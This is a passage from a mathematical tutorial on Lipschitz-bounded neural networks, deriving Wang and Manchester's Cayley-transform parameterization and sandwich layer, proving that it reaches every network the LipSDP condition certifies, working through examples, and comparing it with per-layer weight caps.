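If AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I, the diagonal block is 2Ψₖ², which is diagonal and equals 2Λₖ with Λₖ = Ψₖ². Any Dₖ and Vₖ whose diagonal block is 2Λₖ can be written this way, because taking Ψₖ to be the square root of Λₖ and dividing by √2 Ψₖ gives an Aₖ and a Bₖ that satisfy the equation.

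Training a vector dₖ and putting the exponentials of its entries on the diagonal of Ψₖ keeps Ψₖ positive. The remaining condition is that the rows of the wide matrix [Aₖ Bₖ] have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Equivalently, the tall matrix with Aₖᵀ on top of Bₖᵀ has orthonormal columns.

### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform produces such a matrix from free parameters. Take any square matrix X of size m × m and any matrix Y with m columns, and set

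Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY.

The transform returns a matrix Q with two blocks,

top: (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z),  bottom: −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

The matrix I + Z is always invertible. For any nonzero v, the skew-symmetric part X − Xᵀ contributes nothing to vᵀZv, so vᵀ(I + Z)v = ‖v‖² + ‖Yv‖² > 0, and therefore (I + Z)v ≠ 0.

To see that the columns of Q are orthonormal, note first that I − Z commutes with (I + Z)⁻¹, so the top block is also (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹. With M = (I + Z)⁻¹ for short,

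QᵀQ = Mᵀ[(I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY]M.

The products (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) and (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z) differ only in the sign of the terms Z + Zᵀ, so the second exceeds the first by 2(Z + Zᵀ). The skew-symmetric part of Z cancels in Z + Zᵀ, which leaves 2YᵀY, so the difference is 4YᵀY. The bracket therefore equals (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), the factors M on either side cancel it, and QᵀQ = I.

With one row and one column the transform is a familiar piece of geometry. X drops out, Z = y², and

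a = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²),  b = −2y/(1 + y²).

These are the coordinates of a point on the unit circle, and every point on the circle except (−1, 0) corresponds to exactly one real value of y. At y = 0 the point is (1, 0), at y = −1 it is (0, 1), and as y grows without limit in either direction it approaches (−1, 0) without reaching it.

The same gap exists in higher dimensions. Jauch, Hoff and Dunson (2018) show in *Random orthogonal matrices and the Cayley transform* that the transform can produce a matrix with orthonormal columns exactly when the matrix's top block does not have −1 as an eigenvalue. The matrices it misses form a set of measure zero, so a random draw would almost never produce one.

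The rectangular formula follows from the classical square one, (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ with S skew-symmetric. In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) stack X on Y and pad the result with zero columns until it is square. They subtract its transpose to get S, apply the square formula, and discard the extra columns. With a Schur complement, this requires inverting only one m × m matrix.

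Trockman and Kolter used Q itself as the weight matrix of a layer, where the gap matters more because a square layer built this way cannot represent the map x ↦ −x. Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s would produce the missing matrices, but gradient descent cannot search over a discrete set of signs, and they saw no improvement when they added random signs. For the weights of Wang and Manchester, no gap remains, as the proof below shows.

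### The weight formula

Let Aₖᵀ and Bₖᵀ be the two blocks that the Cayley transform returns for free matrices Xₖ and Yₖ. The weights now follow by comparing the blocks below the diagonal. In H such a block is −ΛₖWₖ, and in PPᵀ it is −VₖDₖ₋₁ᵀ = −2ΨₖBₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁. Since Λₖ = Ψₖ², setting them equal gives

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

The two ends of the network need special values, because the input and output blocks are γI instead of 2Λₖ. At the input, A₋₁ = I and Ψ₋₁ = √(γ/2) I give 2Ψ₋₁² = γI, as required. The last row of H contains −W_L with no multiplier in front, so there D_L = √γ A_L and V_L = √γ B_L. Setting Ψ_L = √(2/γ) I makes the general formula return the right W_L. For two hidden layers, the complete list of weights is

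W₀ = √(2γ) Ψ₀⁻¹B₀,  W₁ = 2Ψ₁⁻¹B₁A₀ᵀΨ₀,  W₂ = √(2γ) B₂A₁ᵀΨ₁.

(Wang and Manchester print Λₖ = ½Ψₖ² in the main text and Λₖ = Ψₖ² in the appendix. The factor cancels between hidden layers, but only the second version agrees with these boundary values. The first would make the top left block of H equal to γI/2.)

The free parameters are one vector dₖ for each hidden layer, one pair Xₖ, Yₖ for each weight matrix, and the biases. If Wₖ maps n inputs to m outputs, Xₖ is m × m and Yₖ is n × m. Each weight matrix depends on the parameters of two neighbouring steps, since Aₖ₋₁ and Ψₖ₋₁ help to determine both Wₖ₋₁ and Wₖ. Wang and Manchester call this an interlacing coupling. It lets one weight matrix be large when its neighbour compensates.

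The smallest network shows how the coupling works. In the previous section, the network y = w₁σ(w₀x) satisfied the condition with γ = 1 exactly when |w₀w₁| ≤ 1, and the average of two permitted networks could break the limit. Here the formula gives

w₀ = √2 e⁻ᵈ b₀,  w₁ = √2 eᵈ a₀b₁,  w₀w₁ = 2a₀b₀ · b₁.

Because a₀² + b₀² = 1, 2a₀b₀ lies between −1 and 1. b₁ also lies in this range, so the product of the weights never exceeds 1 in size. Changing d multiplies one weight by a factor and divides the other by the same factor. The networks (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both have a₀ = b₀ = 1/√2 and b₁ = 1, but d is −1.386 for the first and 1.386 for the second. Averaging their parameters gives d = 0 and the weights (1, 1), which satisfy the limit, whereas averaging their weights gave a product of about 4.5.

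Z contains X to the first power and Y to the second, so doubling both parameters doubles one part of Z and quadruples the other. In practice, Wang and Manchester therefore train rescaled versions, gX/‖X‖ and hY/‖Y‖, where g and h are trainable numbers and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Trockman and Kolter had also found that this kind of normalisation made learning easier.

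### Proof that the map reaches every certified network

Theorem 3.1 of Wang and Manchester states that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a given γ if and only if the weight formula can produce its weights. One direction is already done. Weights from the formula make H = PPᵀ with Λₖ = Ψₖ², so H ⪰ 0. (Their appendix proves this direction differently, with the chordal decomposition from the previous section.)

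For the other direction, suppose that some positive diagonal Λ makes H ⪰ 0 for the given weights. The task is to find parameters that reproduce those weights. Ψₖ has to be the square root of Λₖ, so the entries of dₖ are half the logarithms of the multipliers. The matrices Aₖ and Bₖ come from eliminating the blocks of H one after another with Schur complements. The diagonal blocks that appear along the way are the pivots:

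R₋₁ = γI,  Rₖ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖRₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

with R_L following the same pattern, except that γI replaces 2Λ_L and W_L has no multiplier. Apart from a factor of γ, these are the matrices Xₖ from the layer-by-layer solver in the previous section. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses the fact that H is positive definite exactly when every pivot is.

For weights that come from the formula, the pivots have a simple form:

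Rₖ = 2ΨₖAₖAₖᵀΨₖ.

The identity Rₖ = 2ΨₖAₖAₖᵀΨₖ holds at the input, where both sides are γI. If it holds for Rₖ₋₁ and Aₖ₋₁ is invertible, substituting the weight formula into the recursion cancels every factor of Aₖ₋₁ and Ψₖ₋₁. The subtracted term becomes 2ΨₖBₖBₖᵀΨₖ, so Rₖ = 2Ψₖ(I − BₖBₖᵀ)Ψₖ. Since I − BₖBₖᵀ = AₖAₖᵀ, the identity also holds for Rₖ.

Reading this calculation backwards recovers the parameters. Assume for now that H is positive definite, so that all the pivots are invertible. Start from A₋₁ = I and, for each k in turn, solve the weight formula for Bₖ:

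Bₖ = ½ΨₖWₖΨₖ₋₁⁻¹(Aₖ₋₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The weight formula then holds by construction, but Bₖ might be too large for any Aₖ to satisfy AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I. The pivots rule this out. Multiplying out BₖBₖᵀ and using the form of Rₖ₋₁ gives

I − BₖBₖᵀ = ½Ψₖ⁻¹RₖΨₖ⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is positive definite because Rₖ is. It therefore has a square root Aₖ with AₖAₖᵀ = I − BₖBₖᵀ, this Aₖ gives Rₖ the required form, and the construction can move on to the next layer. At the output the same calculation gives I − B_LB_Lᵀ = R_L/γ.

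The condition H ⪰ 0 also allows singular pivots, for which Aₖ₋₁ has no inverse. Suppose Rₖ₋₁n = 0 for some nonzero vector n. The matrix left after the earlier eliminations is still positive semidefinite, and its quadratic form is zero in the direction n. If ΛₖWₖn were nonzero, a small step from n in a suitable direction would make the form negative, because the cross term is proportional to the step size and the other term to its square. So Wₖn = 0 for every such n, and one can replace the missing inverse with the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere. The formula for Bₖ still reproduces Wₖ, and the rest of the argument also holds with a pseudoinverse in the recursion. If Aₖ₋₁ = 0, the next weight matrix must be zero and the formula gives Bₖ = 0.

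The last obstacle is that the Cayley transform cannot produce an Aₖ with eigenvalue −1. The equation AₖAₖᵀ = I − BₖBₖᵀ does not determine Aₖ uniquely, because AₖO also solves it for any orthogonal matrix O. Replacing Aₖ by AₖO only rotates the next matrix Bₖ₊₁ in the same way, so no weight changes. Wang and Manchester use this freedom to choose an Aₖ without the eigenvalue −1. One choice that always works is the symmetric square root of I − BₖBₖᵀ, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

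It remains to invert the transform. Dropping the index k, the solution is

Z = (I − Aᵀ)(I + Aᵀ)⁻¹,  Y = −Bᵀ(I + Aᵀ)⁻¹,

and X is the part of ½(Z − Zᵀ) below the diagonal. By construction X − Xᵀ equals the skew-symmetric part of Z. Its symmetric part must equal YᵀY, and both work out to (I + A)⁻¹(I − AAᵀ)(I + Aᵀ)⁻¹, because BBᵀ = I − AAᵀ. This completes the proof.

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, reach an equivalent parameterization one layer at a time. They attach to each layer a matrix that coincides with the pivot Rₖ, and prove a small matrix inequality linking it to the one before. Multiplying that inequality by the differences between two runs of the network gives

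Δzₖ₊₁ᵀRₖΔzₖ₊₁ ≤ ΔzₖᵀRₖ₋₁Δzₖ.

The pivots thus define a distance at each layer, and the distance between two signals never increases as they pass through the network. The squared distance is γ‖Δx‖² at the input and at least ‖Δy‖²/γ at the output, which gives the Lipschitz bound. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* interprets the ECLipsE recursion the same way. Since Rₖ = 2ΨₖAₖAₖᵀΨₖ, the distance is the Euclidean length of √2 AₖᵀΨₖΔzₖ₊₁, so the network can be split into separate 1-Lipschitz layers.

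Pauli and colleagues assume that the matrices they invert are nonsingular, and report that they always were in their experiments. The singular case still matters because a very simple network requires it.

### The absolute value, decoded

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has weights W₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, 1). The previous section showed that Λ = I certifies its true Lipschitz constant of 1, so by Theorem 3.1, parameters exist for γ = 1 and Ψ₀ = I.

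The first weight formula is W₀ = √2 B₀, which gives B₀ = (1/√2)(1, −1) as a column. Then I − B₀B₀ᵀ has all four entries equal to ½, and a suitable square root is

```
A₀  =  (1/√2) [ 1   0 ]
              [ 1   0 ]
```

This matrix is singular, with eigenvalues 0.707 and 0. The pivot 2A₀A₀ᵀ has all entries equal to 1 and maps (1, −1) to zero. The second weight matrix must also map this vector to zero, and it does, since 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0. B₁ = [1 0] solves the equation for the output weights, W₁ = √2 B₁A₀ᵀ. Because B₁ already has length 1, A₁ = 0.

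Inverting the Cayley transform for the first step gives

```
X₀  =  [ 0       0 ]        Y₀  =  [ −0.414   1 ]
       [ 0.414   0 ]
```

where 0.414 stands for √2 − 1. For the output step, X₁ = 0 and Y₁ is the column (−1, 0).

To check the result forwards, compute Z from X₀ and Y₀:

```
Z         =  [ 0.172   −0.828 ]
             [ 0        1     ]

(I + Z)⁻¹  =  [ 0.854    0.354 ]
             [ 0        0.5   ]
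```

Multiplying (I + Z)⁻¹ by I − Z gives A₀ᵀ, whose top row is (0.707, 0.707) and whose bottom row is zero. The product −2Y₀(I + Z)⁻¹ gives B₀ᵀ, which is (0.707, −0.707). Multiplying B₀ by √2 recovers the weights (1, −1), and √2 B₁A₀ᵀ recovers (1, 1).

Suppose we change a parameter arbitrarily, setting X₀ to zero and leaving the others alone. The weights become W₀ = (0.540, −1.302) and W₁ = (1.191, 0.540), to three decimals. With zero biases, the new network has slope 0.64 for positive x and −0.70 for negative x, so it still satisfies the limit of 1. The product of the two weight matrices' spectral norms is about 1.84, so a method that capped that product at 1 would have excluded this network.

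### What completeness covers

The theorem covers all weights for which some positive diagonal Λ makes H ⪰ 0 with the chosen γ. This includes networks whose certified bound is smaller than γ, because raising γ only adds a nonnegative amount to two diagonal blocks of H.

The parameterization does not include every network whose true Lipschitz constant is at most γ. It misses the same networks as the certificate from which Wang and Manchester derived it. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its constant is 1, but no choice of multipliers certifies a bound below 2. Decoding this network with γ = 1 and Ψ₀ = I fails at the second step. The first weight matrix is the same as for |x|, so the pivot again vanishes in the direction (1, −1), but the output weights are now (1, −1), which is not orthogonal to that direction.

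The map cannot produce some weights, but this matters less if it can produce others that compute the same function. The single neuron ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for every input above −10, and both of its weights are 1, so the map can produce it with γ = 1. If the inputs lie in a known range, a large enough bias recovers the function that the two-neuron network computes.

The map is also far from one-to-one. Many choices of Λ may certify the same weights, each Aₖ can be rotated, and Xₖ matters only through Xₖ − Xₖᵀ. Completeness guarantees that parameters exist for every certified network, but not that gradient descent will find the best ones.

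*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* extends the factorization to residual networks, in which a block's input is added to its output. This skip connection puts nonzero blocks in the far corners of the matrix, so the last row of the triangular factor fills with nonzero blocks and a bidiagonal P is no longer enough. The paper instead factors the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal and D holds the pivots, and requires every pivot to be positive definite. This gives all the weights that the semidefinite condition permits, except for a set of measure zero on which a pivot is singular. Such a strict requirement would exclude the |x| network at γ = 1 but admit it at any larger γ.

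## The sandwich layer and the role of each factor

The weight formula Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁ is awkward to program one layer at a time, because each weight matrix depends on parameters from two neighbouring steps. Wang and Manchester remove this overlap with a change of variables that turns the network into a stack of self-contained layers.

### Cutting the network in a different place

Splitting the 2 evenly turns each weight matrix into a product of two parts:

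Wₖ = (√2 Ψₖ⁻¹Bₖ)(√2 Aₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁).

The left part contains only parameters with index k, and the right part only parameters with index k − 1. An ordinary layer starts with the multiplication by Wₖ and ends after the activation. Suppose we move the boundary to the middle of the weight matrix instead, so that the signal passing from one layer to the next is

hₖ = √2 Aₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁zₖ.

(Wang and Manchester print the index k on A and Ψ here, but their layer equations need k − 1.) With the special values A₋₁ = I and Ψ₋₁ = √(γ/2) I at the input, the whole network becomes

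h₀ = √γ x,
hₖ₊₁ = √2 AₖᵀΨₖσ(√2 Ψₖ⁻¹Bₖhₖ + bₖ),
y = √γ B_Lh_L + b_L.

The middle line is the sandwich layer. Without the indices it reads

h_out = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh_in + b),  where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Each sandwich layer places the activation between two linear maps and has its own X, Y, d and b. The ordinary weights remain coupled. In sandwich layer k, changing Xₖ alters both Aₖ and Bₖ, which changes two weight matrices because Bₖ is part of Wₖ and Aₖ is part of Wₖ₊₁.

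If every sandwich layer has Lipschitz bound 1, the network has bound √γ · √γ‖B_L‖. This is at most γ, because B_LB_Lᵀ = I − A_LA_Lᵀ implies ‖B_L‖ ≤ 1. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights for dense layers but puts all of γ at the input. Both arrangements give the same set of functions, since multiplying every Ψₖ by √γ converts the first into the second.

### Two proofs of the bound

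Theorem 3.2 of Wang and Manchester states that the sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. Their proof treats the layer as a small network with one hidden layer, whose weights are W₀ = √2 Ψ⁻¹B and W₁ = √2 AᵀΨ. For such a network and γ = 1, the LipSDP condition shrinks to 2Λ − ΛW₀W₀ᵀΛ − W₁ᵀW₁ ⪰ 0. With the multiplier Λ = Ψ², the left-hand side is

2Ψ² − 2ΨBBᵀΨ − 2ΨAAᵀΨ = 2Ψ(I − AAᵀ − BBᵀ)Ψ = 0.

The zero matrix is positive semidefinite, so the Schur complement gives H ⪰ 0 and the bound follows.

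A direct proof needs no matrix inequality. Take two inputs that differ by Δh. Each neuron's output changes by its slope times the change in its input, and the slopes form a diagonal matrix J with entries between 0 and 1. The layer's output therefore changes by

√2 AᵀΨ · J · √2 Ψ⁻¹B Δh = 2AᵀJB Δh.

Ψ cancels because diagonal matrices commute. Where the layer is differentiable, 2AᵀJB is also its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

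It remains to show that this matrix has spectral norm at most 1. For unit vectors u and v, write a = Au and c = Bv. Then

uᵀ(2AᵀJB)v = Σᵢ 2Jᵢᵢaᵢcᵢ ≤ Σᵢ ½(aᵢ + cᵢ)² = ½‖Au + Bv‖².

The inequality uses the polarization identity 4aᵢcᵢ = (aᵢ + cᵢ)² − (aᵢ − cᵢ)². Dropping the last square and replacing Jᵢᵢ by 1 can only increase each term. The matrix [A B] has orthonormal rows, so multiplying by it never lengthens a vector. Stacking u on v gives a vector of squared length 2, so ‖Au + Bv‖² ≤ 2 and the whole expression is at most 1. Since u and v were arbitrary, the norm of 2AᵀJB is at most 1.

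An activation's slope must stay between 0 and 1. Barbara, Revay and colleagues state only that the maximum slope must be 1 in *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl*, a paper on a software package for such networks. The absolute value meets that condition but breaks the Lipschitz bound, because its slope is −1 for negative inputs. The previous section found factors A₀ and B₀ for which a ReLU layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. With the absolute value as activation, the same factors give |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 2. GELU, an activation common in language models, has a negative slope for some inputs, so dividing it by its largest slope is not enough to make it safe.

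### What A and B do

In a layer of width 1, A and B are two numbers with A² + B² = 1, so we can write A = cos θ and B = sin θ. If the activation has slope s, the layer has slope

2s cos θ sin θ = s sin 2θ.

The layer's steepest possible slope is therefore |sin 2θ|. It is 1 at θ = 45°, where A and B are equal, and ½ at 15°. It falls to 0 at 0°, where B = 0 cancels the input, and at 90°, where A = 0 cancels the activation's output.

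The case θ = 15° also shows that the zero in the first proof does not mean that the layer attains slope 1. The multiplier Ψ² certifies a bound of exactly 1 for every θ, but a different multiplier would certify ½ in this case.

In a wider layer, row i of B determines which input direction neuron i responds to, and row i of A determines which output direction it changes. Call these rows βᵢ and αᵢ. The diagonal entries of AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I say that ‖αᵢ‖² + ‖βᵢ‖² = 1, so each neuron has a fixed budget to divide between input and output, as in the layer of width 1. The other entries say that, for any two neurons,

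αᵢ · αⱼ + βᵢ · βⱼ = 0.

Two neurons that respond to similar input directions must push the output in opposing directions, because otherwise their slopes could add up to more than 1. In |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two neurons respond to opposite inputs and push the output the same way, so the product of their input weights cancels the product of their output weights. The map cannot produce the identity network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at γ = 1, because both products would be negative and could not sum to zero.

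The equation AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I also prevents A and B from both being small. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) uses this to fine-tune large pretrained models. The usual method, LoRA, adds to each pretrained weight matrix a correction formed from two thin matrices. It starts with one of these factors at zero and the other small, so the first gradients are small and noisy. If the two factors come from the Cayley transform instead, the correction can still start at zero, but the nonzero factor then has orthonormal rows, so its size no longer makes the gradient with respect to the zero factor small.

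The sandwich layer behaves the same way. In a layer of width 1 with its activation removed, setting the free parameter y to 0 gives a slope of 0, but the derivative of the slope with respect to y is −4 there.

### What Ψ does

Ψ cancelled in the second proof, so it has no effect on the bound. To explain what it does, Wang and Manchester look at the activation together with the scalings on either side,

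u = Ψσ(Ψ⁻¹v + b).

According to the sandwich-layer paper, Ψ can change the shape and shift the position of each neuron's activation while keeping its slopes between 0 and 1, which lets the optimizer search over "a rich set of activations".

For a single neuron with ψ > 0 and no bias, the graph of ψσ(v/ψ) is the graph of σ magnified ψ times in both directions. When σ is tanh, the slope at zero stays 1, but the neuron remains close to the identity over a longer range as ψ grows. An input of 3 gives about 2.91 with ψ = 10, 0.995 with ψ = 1, and 0.1 with ψ = 0.1, where the output has levelled off. Changing A and B cannot reproduce this effect, because a tanh layer of width 1 with Ψ fixed at 1 never produces an output larger than √2.

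The graph of ReLU consists of two rays from the origin, and magnifying it leaves it unchanged. Algebraically,

ψ ReLU(v/ψ + b) = ReLU(v + ψb).

A ReLU layer with scaling Ψ and bias b therefore computes the same function as one with Ψ = I and bias Ψb. Ψ shifts the activation without changing its shape, and the bias can already provide that shift, so Ψ gives the optimizer no new functions to search over. The description of Ψ is accurate for tanh but overstates its effect for ReLU, the default activation in Wang and Manchester's experiments.

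They can still affect training. Under plain gradient descent, a step on b changes the effective bias ψb in proportion to ψ², so for the same gradient with respect to ψb, the change is four times as large with ψ = 2 as with ψ = 1.

This does not contradict the completeness theorem, which concerns weights. The formula needs Ψ = diag(½, 2) to reproduce the earlier network's weight matrices, diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), at γ = 1. With ReLU, that network computes the same function as one whose weight matrices are both the identity, for which Ψ = I is enough. With tanh, the two networks compute different functions, and the formula needs a Ψ other than I to produce the first.

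Ψ also cannot make a shallow activation steeper, because it divides each activation's input by the same number that it multiplies the output by. The sigmoid has slope at most ¼, so a sandwich layer using it has Lipschitz constant at most ¼. Across a stack of eight such layers, the output could change by at most 1/65,536 as much as the input. Multiplying the sigmoid by 4 solves this, and Wang and Manchester allow for such rescaling in their assumption on σ.

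### The layer without its activation

Removing the activation from a sandwich layer leaves h_out = 2AᵀBh_in plus a constant. Proposition 3.3 of Wang and Manchester states that the matrices 2AᵀB are exactly those with spectral norm at most 1. None can have a larger norm, because 2AᵀB is the matrix 2AᵀJB with J = I.

Conversely, take any W with ‖W‖ ≤ 1. Its singular value decomposition is W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values wᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since every wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, there is an angle θᵢ between 0° and 45° with sin 2θᵢ = wᵢ. Put the cosines of these angles on the diagonal of a square matrix C and the sines on the diagonal of a matrix S of the same shape as Σ. (If W has more rows than columns, the extra angles are zero.) Then set

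A = UCUᵀ,  B = USVᵀ.

Since cos²θᵢ + sin²θᵢ = 1, we have AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The product 2AᵀB equals UΣVᵀ = W because 2 cos θᵢ sin θᵢ = wᵢ. For example, a singular value of 0.6 needs an angle of about 18.4°. The eigenvalues of A are the cosines, all at least 0.707, so none is −1 and the Cayley transform can produce this A and B. The construction amounts to a separate layer of width 1 for each singular value.

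The factors A = I/√2 and B = −I/√2 give the map x ↦ −x, which a square orthogonal layer built directly from the Cayley transform cannot represent. Other choices of factors give maps that shrink some directions and preserve others, whereas an orthogonal layer must preserve all of them.

Like the product 2AᵀB, B alone can be any matrix of norm at most 1, because the symmetric square root of I − BBᵀ is always a suitable A. The network's last step can therefore use B_L by itself.

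Wang and colleagues generalise the proposition by placing a nonnegative diagonal matrix D between the factors. The products 2AᵀDB are exactly the matrices whose kth largest singular value is at most the kth largest entry of D, for every k. In LoRA, this bound limits the rank and size of the correction. They also give a nonlinear version, in which two diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ replace Ψ and Ψ⁻¹, and the entries of D₁D₂ must not exceed those of D. The sandwich layer is the case D₁D₂ = D = I.

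### Implementing a dense layer

A dense sandwich layer with p inputs and q outputs has q neurons, and A is q × q. The first two lines of `factors` in the pseudocode below apply the weight normalization from the previous section. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

```
trainable:  X (q × q),  Y (p × q),  d (q),  b (q),  numbers g, r

factors():
    X̂  = g · X / ‖X‖
    Ŷ  = r · Y / ‖Y‖
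    Z  = X̂ − X̂ᵀ + ŶᵀŶ
    M  = inverse(I + Z)
    Aᵀ = M (I − Z)
    Bᵀ = −2 Ŷ M
    return A, B, exp(d)

layer(h):
    A, B, ψ = factors()
    v = √2 · (B h) / ψ + b        # entry by entry
    return √2 · Aᵀ (ψ · σ(v))
```

A full network with Lipschitz bound γ multiplies the input by √γ, applies the hidden layers, multiplies by √γ again, and ends with B_Lh + b_L. Automatic differentiation computes the gradients.

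Wang and Manchester have published PyTorch code for the layer. The Julia package RobustNeuralNetworks.jl provides a dense version called `SandwichFC`, with nearly the same interface as an ordinary dense layer in the machine-learning library Flux. Setting its `output_layer` option to true gives the final step that uses B alone, as the package's *Model Wrappers* explains. The package does not include the convolutional version, but Barbara and colleagues plan to add it.

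According to RobustNeuralNetworks.jl's *Model Parameterisations*, users can also make γ trainable. The guarantee then holds for the final trained value of γ rather than one chosen in advance. Without a penalty on γ, minimising the training loss may well make it large.

### Merging trained layers

After training, one can multiply the two linear maps between neighbouring activations into a single ordinary weight matrix. The biases do not change.

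```
F = √γ · I
for k = 0, …, L − 1:
    Wₖ = √2 Ψₖ⁻¹ Bₖ F
    F  = √2 Aₖᵀ Ψₖ
W_L = √γ B_L F
```

For example, with one hidden neuron, γ = 4, θ = 30°, ψ = 2 and B_L = 1, the merged network is y = 4.90 σ(0.71x + b₀) + b₁, to two decimals. Its slope is at most 4 sin 60° ≈ 3.46.

The merged network needs one matrix multiplication per step instead of two. Pauli and colleagues also use this loop during training, computing each weight matrix from the previous layer's factor F. Merging works only if there is nothing nonlinear between the two maps. A designer may place another 1-Lipschitz operation there, such as a second activation, and the bound still holds, but the two maps must then stay separate.

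RobustNeuralNetworks.jl offers both forms. `SandwichFC` and its whole-network version, `DiffLBDN`, recompute the weights from the free parameters at every call. This is convenient when an update follows each call, as in training an image classifier. `LBDN` instead computes the merged weights once and stores them, which helps in reinforcement learning, where a program may run the network hundreds of times between updates. On a small control task with 512 neurons, Barbara and colleagues found that recomputing the weights at every call made training about ten times slower.

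During training, the program must build the merged network inside the loss function. Otherwise, automatic differentiation cannot trace the merged weights back to the free parameters and returns zero gradients. Training the merged weights directly would give nonzero gradients but lose the Lipschitz guarantee.

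## How much tighter than bounding each layer separately

The merged weight matrices of a sandwich network can have spectral norms above 1 even when the network's Lipschitz bound is 1. Most competing designs instead build every linear layer so that its weight matrix satisfies ‖W‖ ≤ 1, and place an activation with Lipschitz bound 1 between the layers. The product of the spectral norms is then at most 1, and scaling the input or output gives any other bound γ.

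### Ways to cap a weight matrix

These methods all compute W from a freely trained matrix V. In the table, S is the skew-symmetric matrix V − Vᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix defined below.

| Method | Weight matrix W | Singular values of W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | V/‖V‖ | Largest is 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ | All 1 |
| Matrix exponential | exp(S) | All 1 |
| Inverse square root | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | All 1 |
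| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | V D^(−1/2) | At most 1 |

Spectral normalization sets only a weight matrix's largest singular value to 1. The others may be smaller, and the layer then shrinks its input along the corresponding directions. Anil, Lucas and Grosse found in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018) that training rarely brings all the singular values up to 1.

Orthogonal layers fix every singular value at 1. The matrix exponential of S is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−S), is also its inverse. If S is a 2 × 2 matrix with t and −t off the diagonal, exp(S) rotates the plane by the angle t, while the Cayley transform rotates it by 2 arctan t and so never reaches 180°. The inverse square root keeps the singular directions of V and replaces its singular values with 1. Wang and Manchester print the exponent as −1, which would not give an orthogonal matrix. Brau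 and colleagues list other maps, including one built from reflections, I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Anil and colleagues use the Björck iteration, which converges to the matrix that the inverse square root would give but needs only matrix multiplications. Each step of its simplest version turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They run two or three steps at a time during most of training and 15 or more at the end, when the bound has to hold accurately.

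Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid iterations and matrix inverses by rescaling each column of V. Write G = VᵀV for the matrix of inner products between columns, and let Dᵢᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. Then for any vector u,

uᵀ(D − G)u = Σ |Gᵢⱼ| (uᵢ ∓ uⱼ)² ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over pairs i < j and the sign is minus when Gᵢⱼ is positive and plus when it is negative. So G ⪯ D, and WᵀW = D^(−1/2) G D^(−1/2) ⪯ I, which means ‖W‖ ≤ 1.

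If the columns of V are orthogonal, W has orthonormal columns and the estimate is exact. For other matrices, the estimate can shrink W more than necessary. For example, three unit columns in the plane, 120° apart, have inner products of −½, so every Dᵢᵢ is 2 and W has norm 0.87 when it could have norm 1. According to Prach and Lampert, the optimizer therefore tends toward nearly orthogonal matrices, since these leave it the most room to fit the data.

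### What the cap costs

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two weight matrices, each with spectral norm √2. Dividing each matrix by √2 meets a per-layer cap of 1, but the network then computes |x|/2. The LMI certifies the original network's true Lipschitz constant of 1, so a sandwich layer can represent |x| without scaling it down.

No choice of weights lets a capped network with one hidden layer represent the absolute value function. Let a be the vector of input weights and c the vector of output weights, each of length at most 1. The slope of the network at any input is Σ cᵢsᵢaᵢ, where sᵢ is the slope of neuron i and lies between 0 and 1. Between any two inputs, the slope can therefore change by at most Σ |cᵢaᵢ| ≤ ‖c‖‖a‖ ≤ 1. The slope of the absolute value function changes by 2, from −1 to 1.

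Anil and colleagues prove a limit on networks of any depth that have a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that act on each neuron separately, never decrease, and have Lipschitz bound 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

The proof starts at the output. The gradient is a product that begins with the row vector W_LJ, where the diagonal matrix J contains the slopes sᵢ of the last hidden layer. Every factor in the product has norm at most 1, so a gradient of length 1 requires ‖W_LJ‖ = ‖W_L‖ = 1. With wᵢ for the entries of W_L,

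‖W_L‖² − ‖W_LJ‖² = Σ (1 − sᵢ²)wᵢ² = 0,

so every neuron with a nonzero output weight has slope 1. This holds at almost every input, which means that these neurons do nothing except add a constant. The last two linear maps then merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before.

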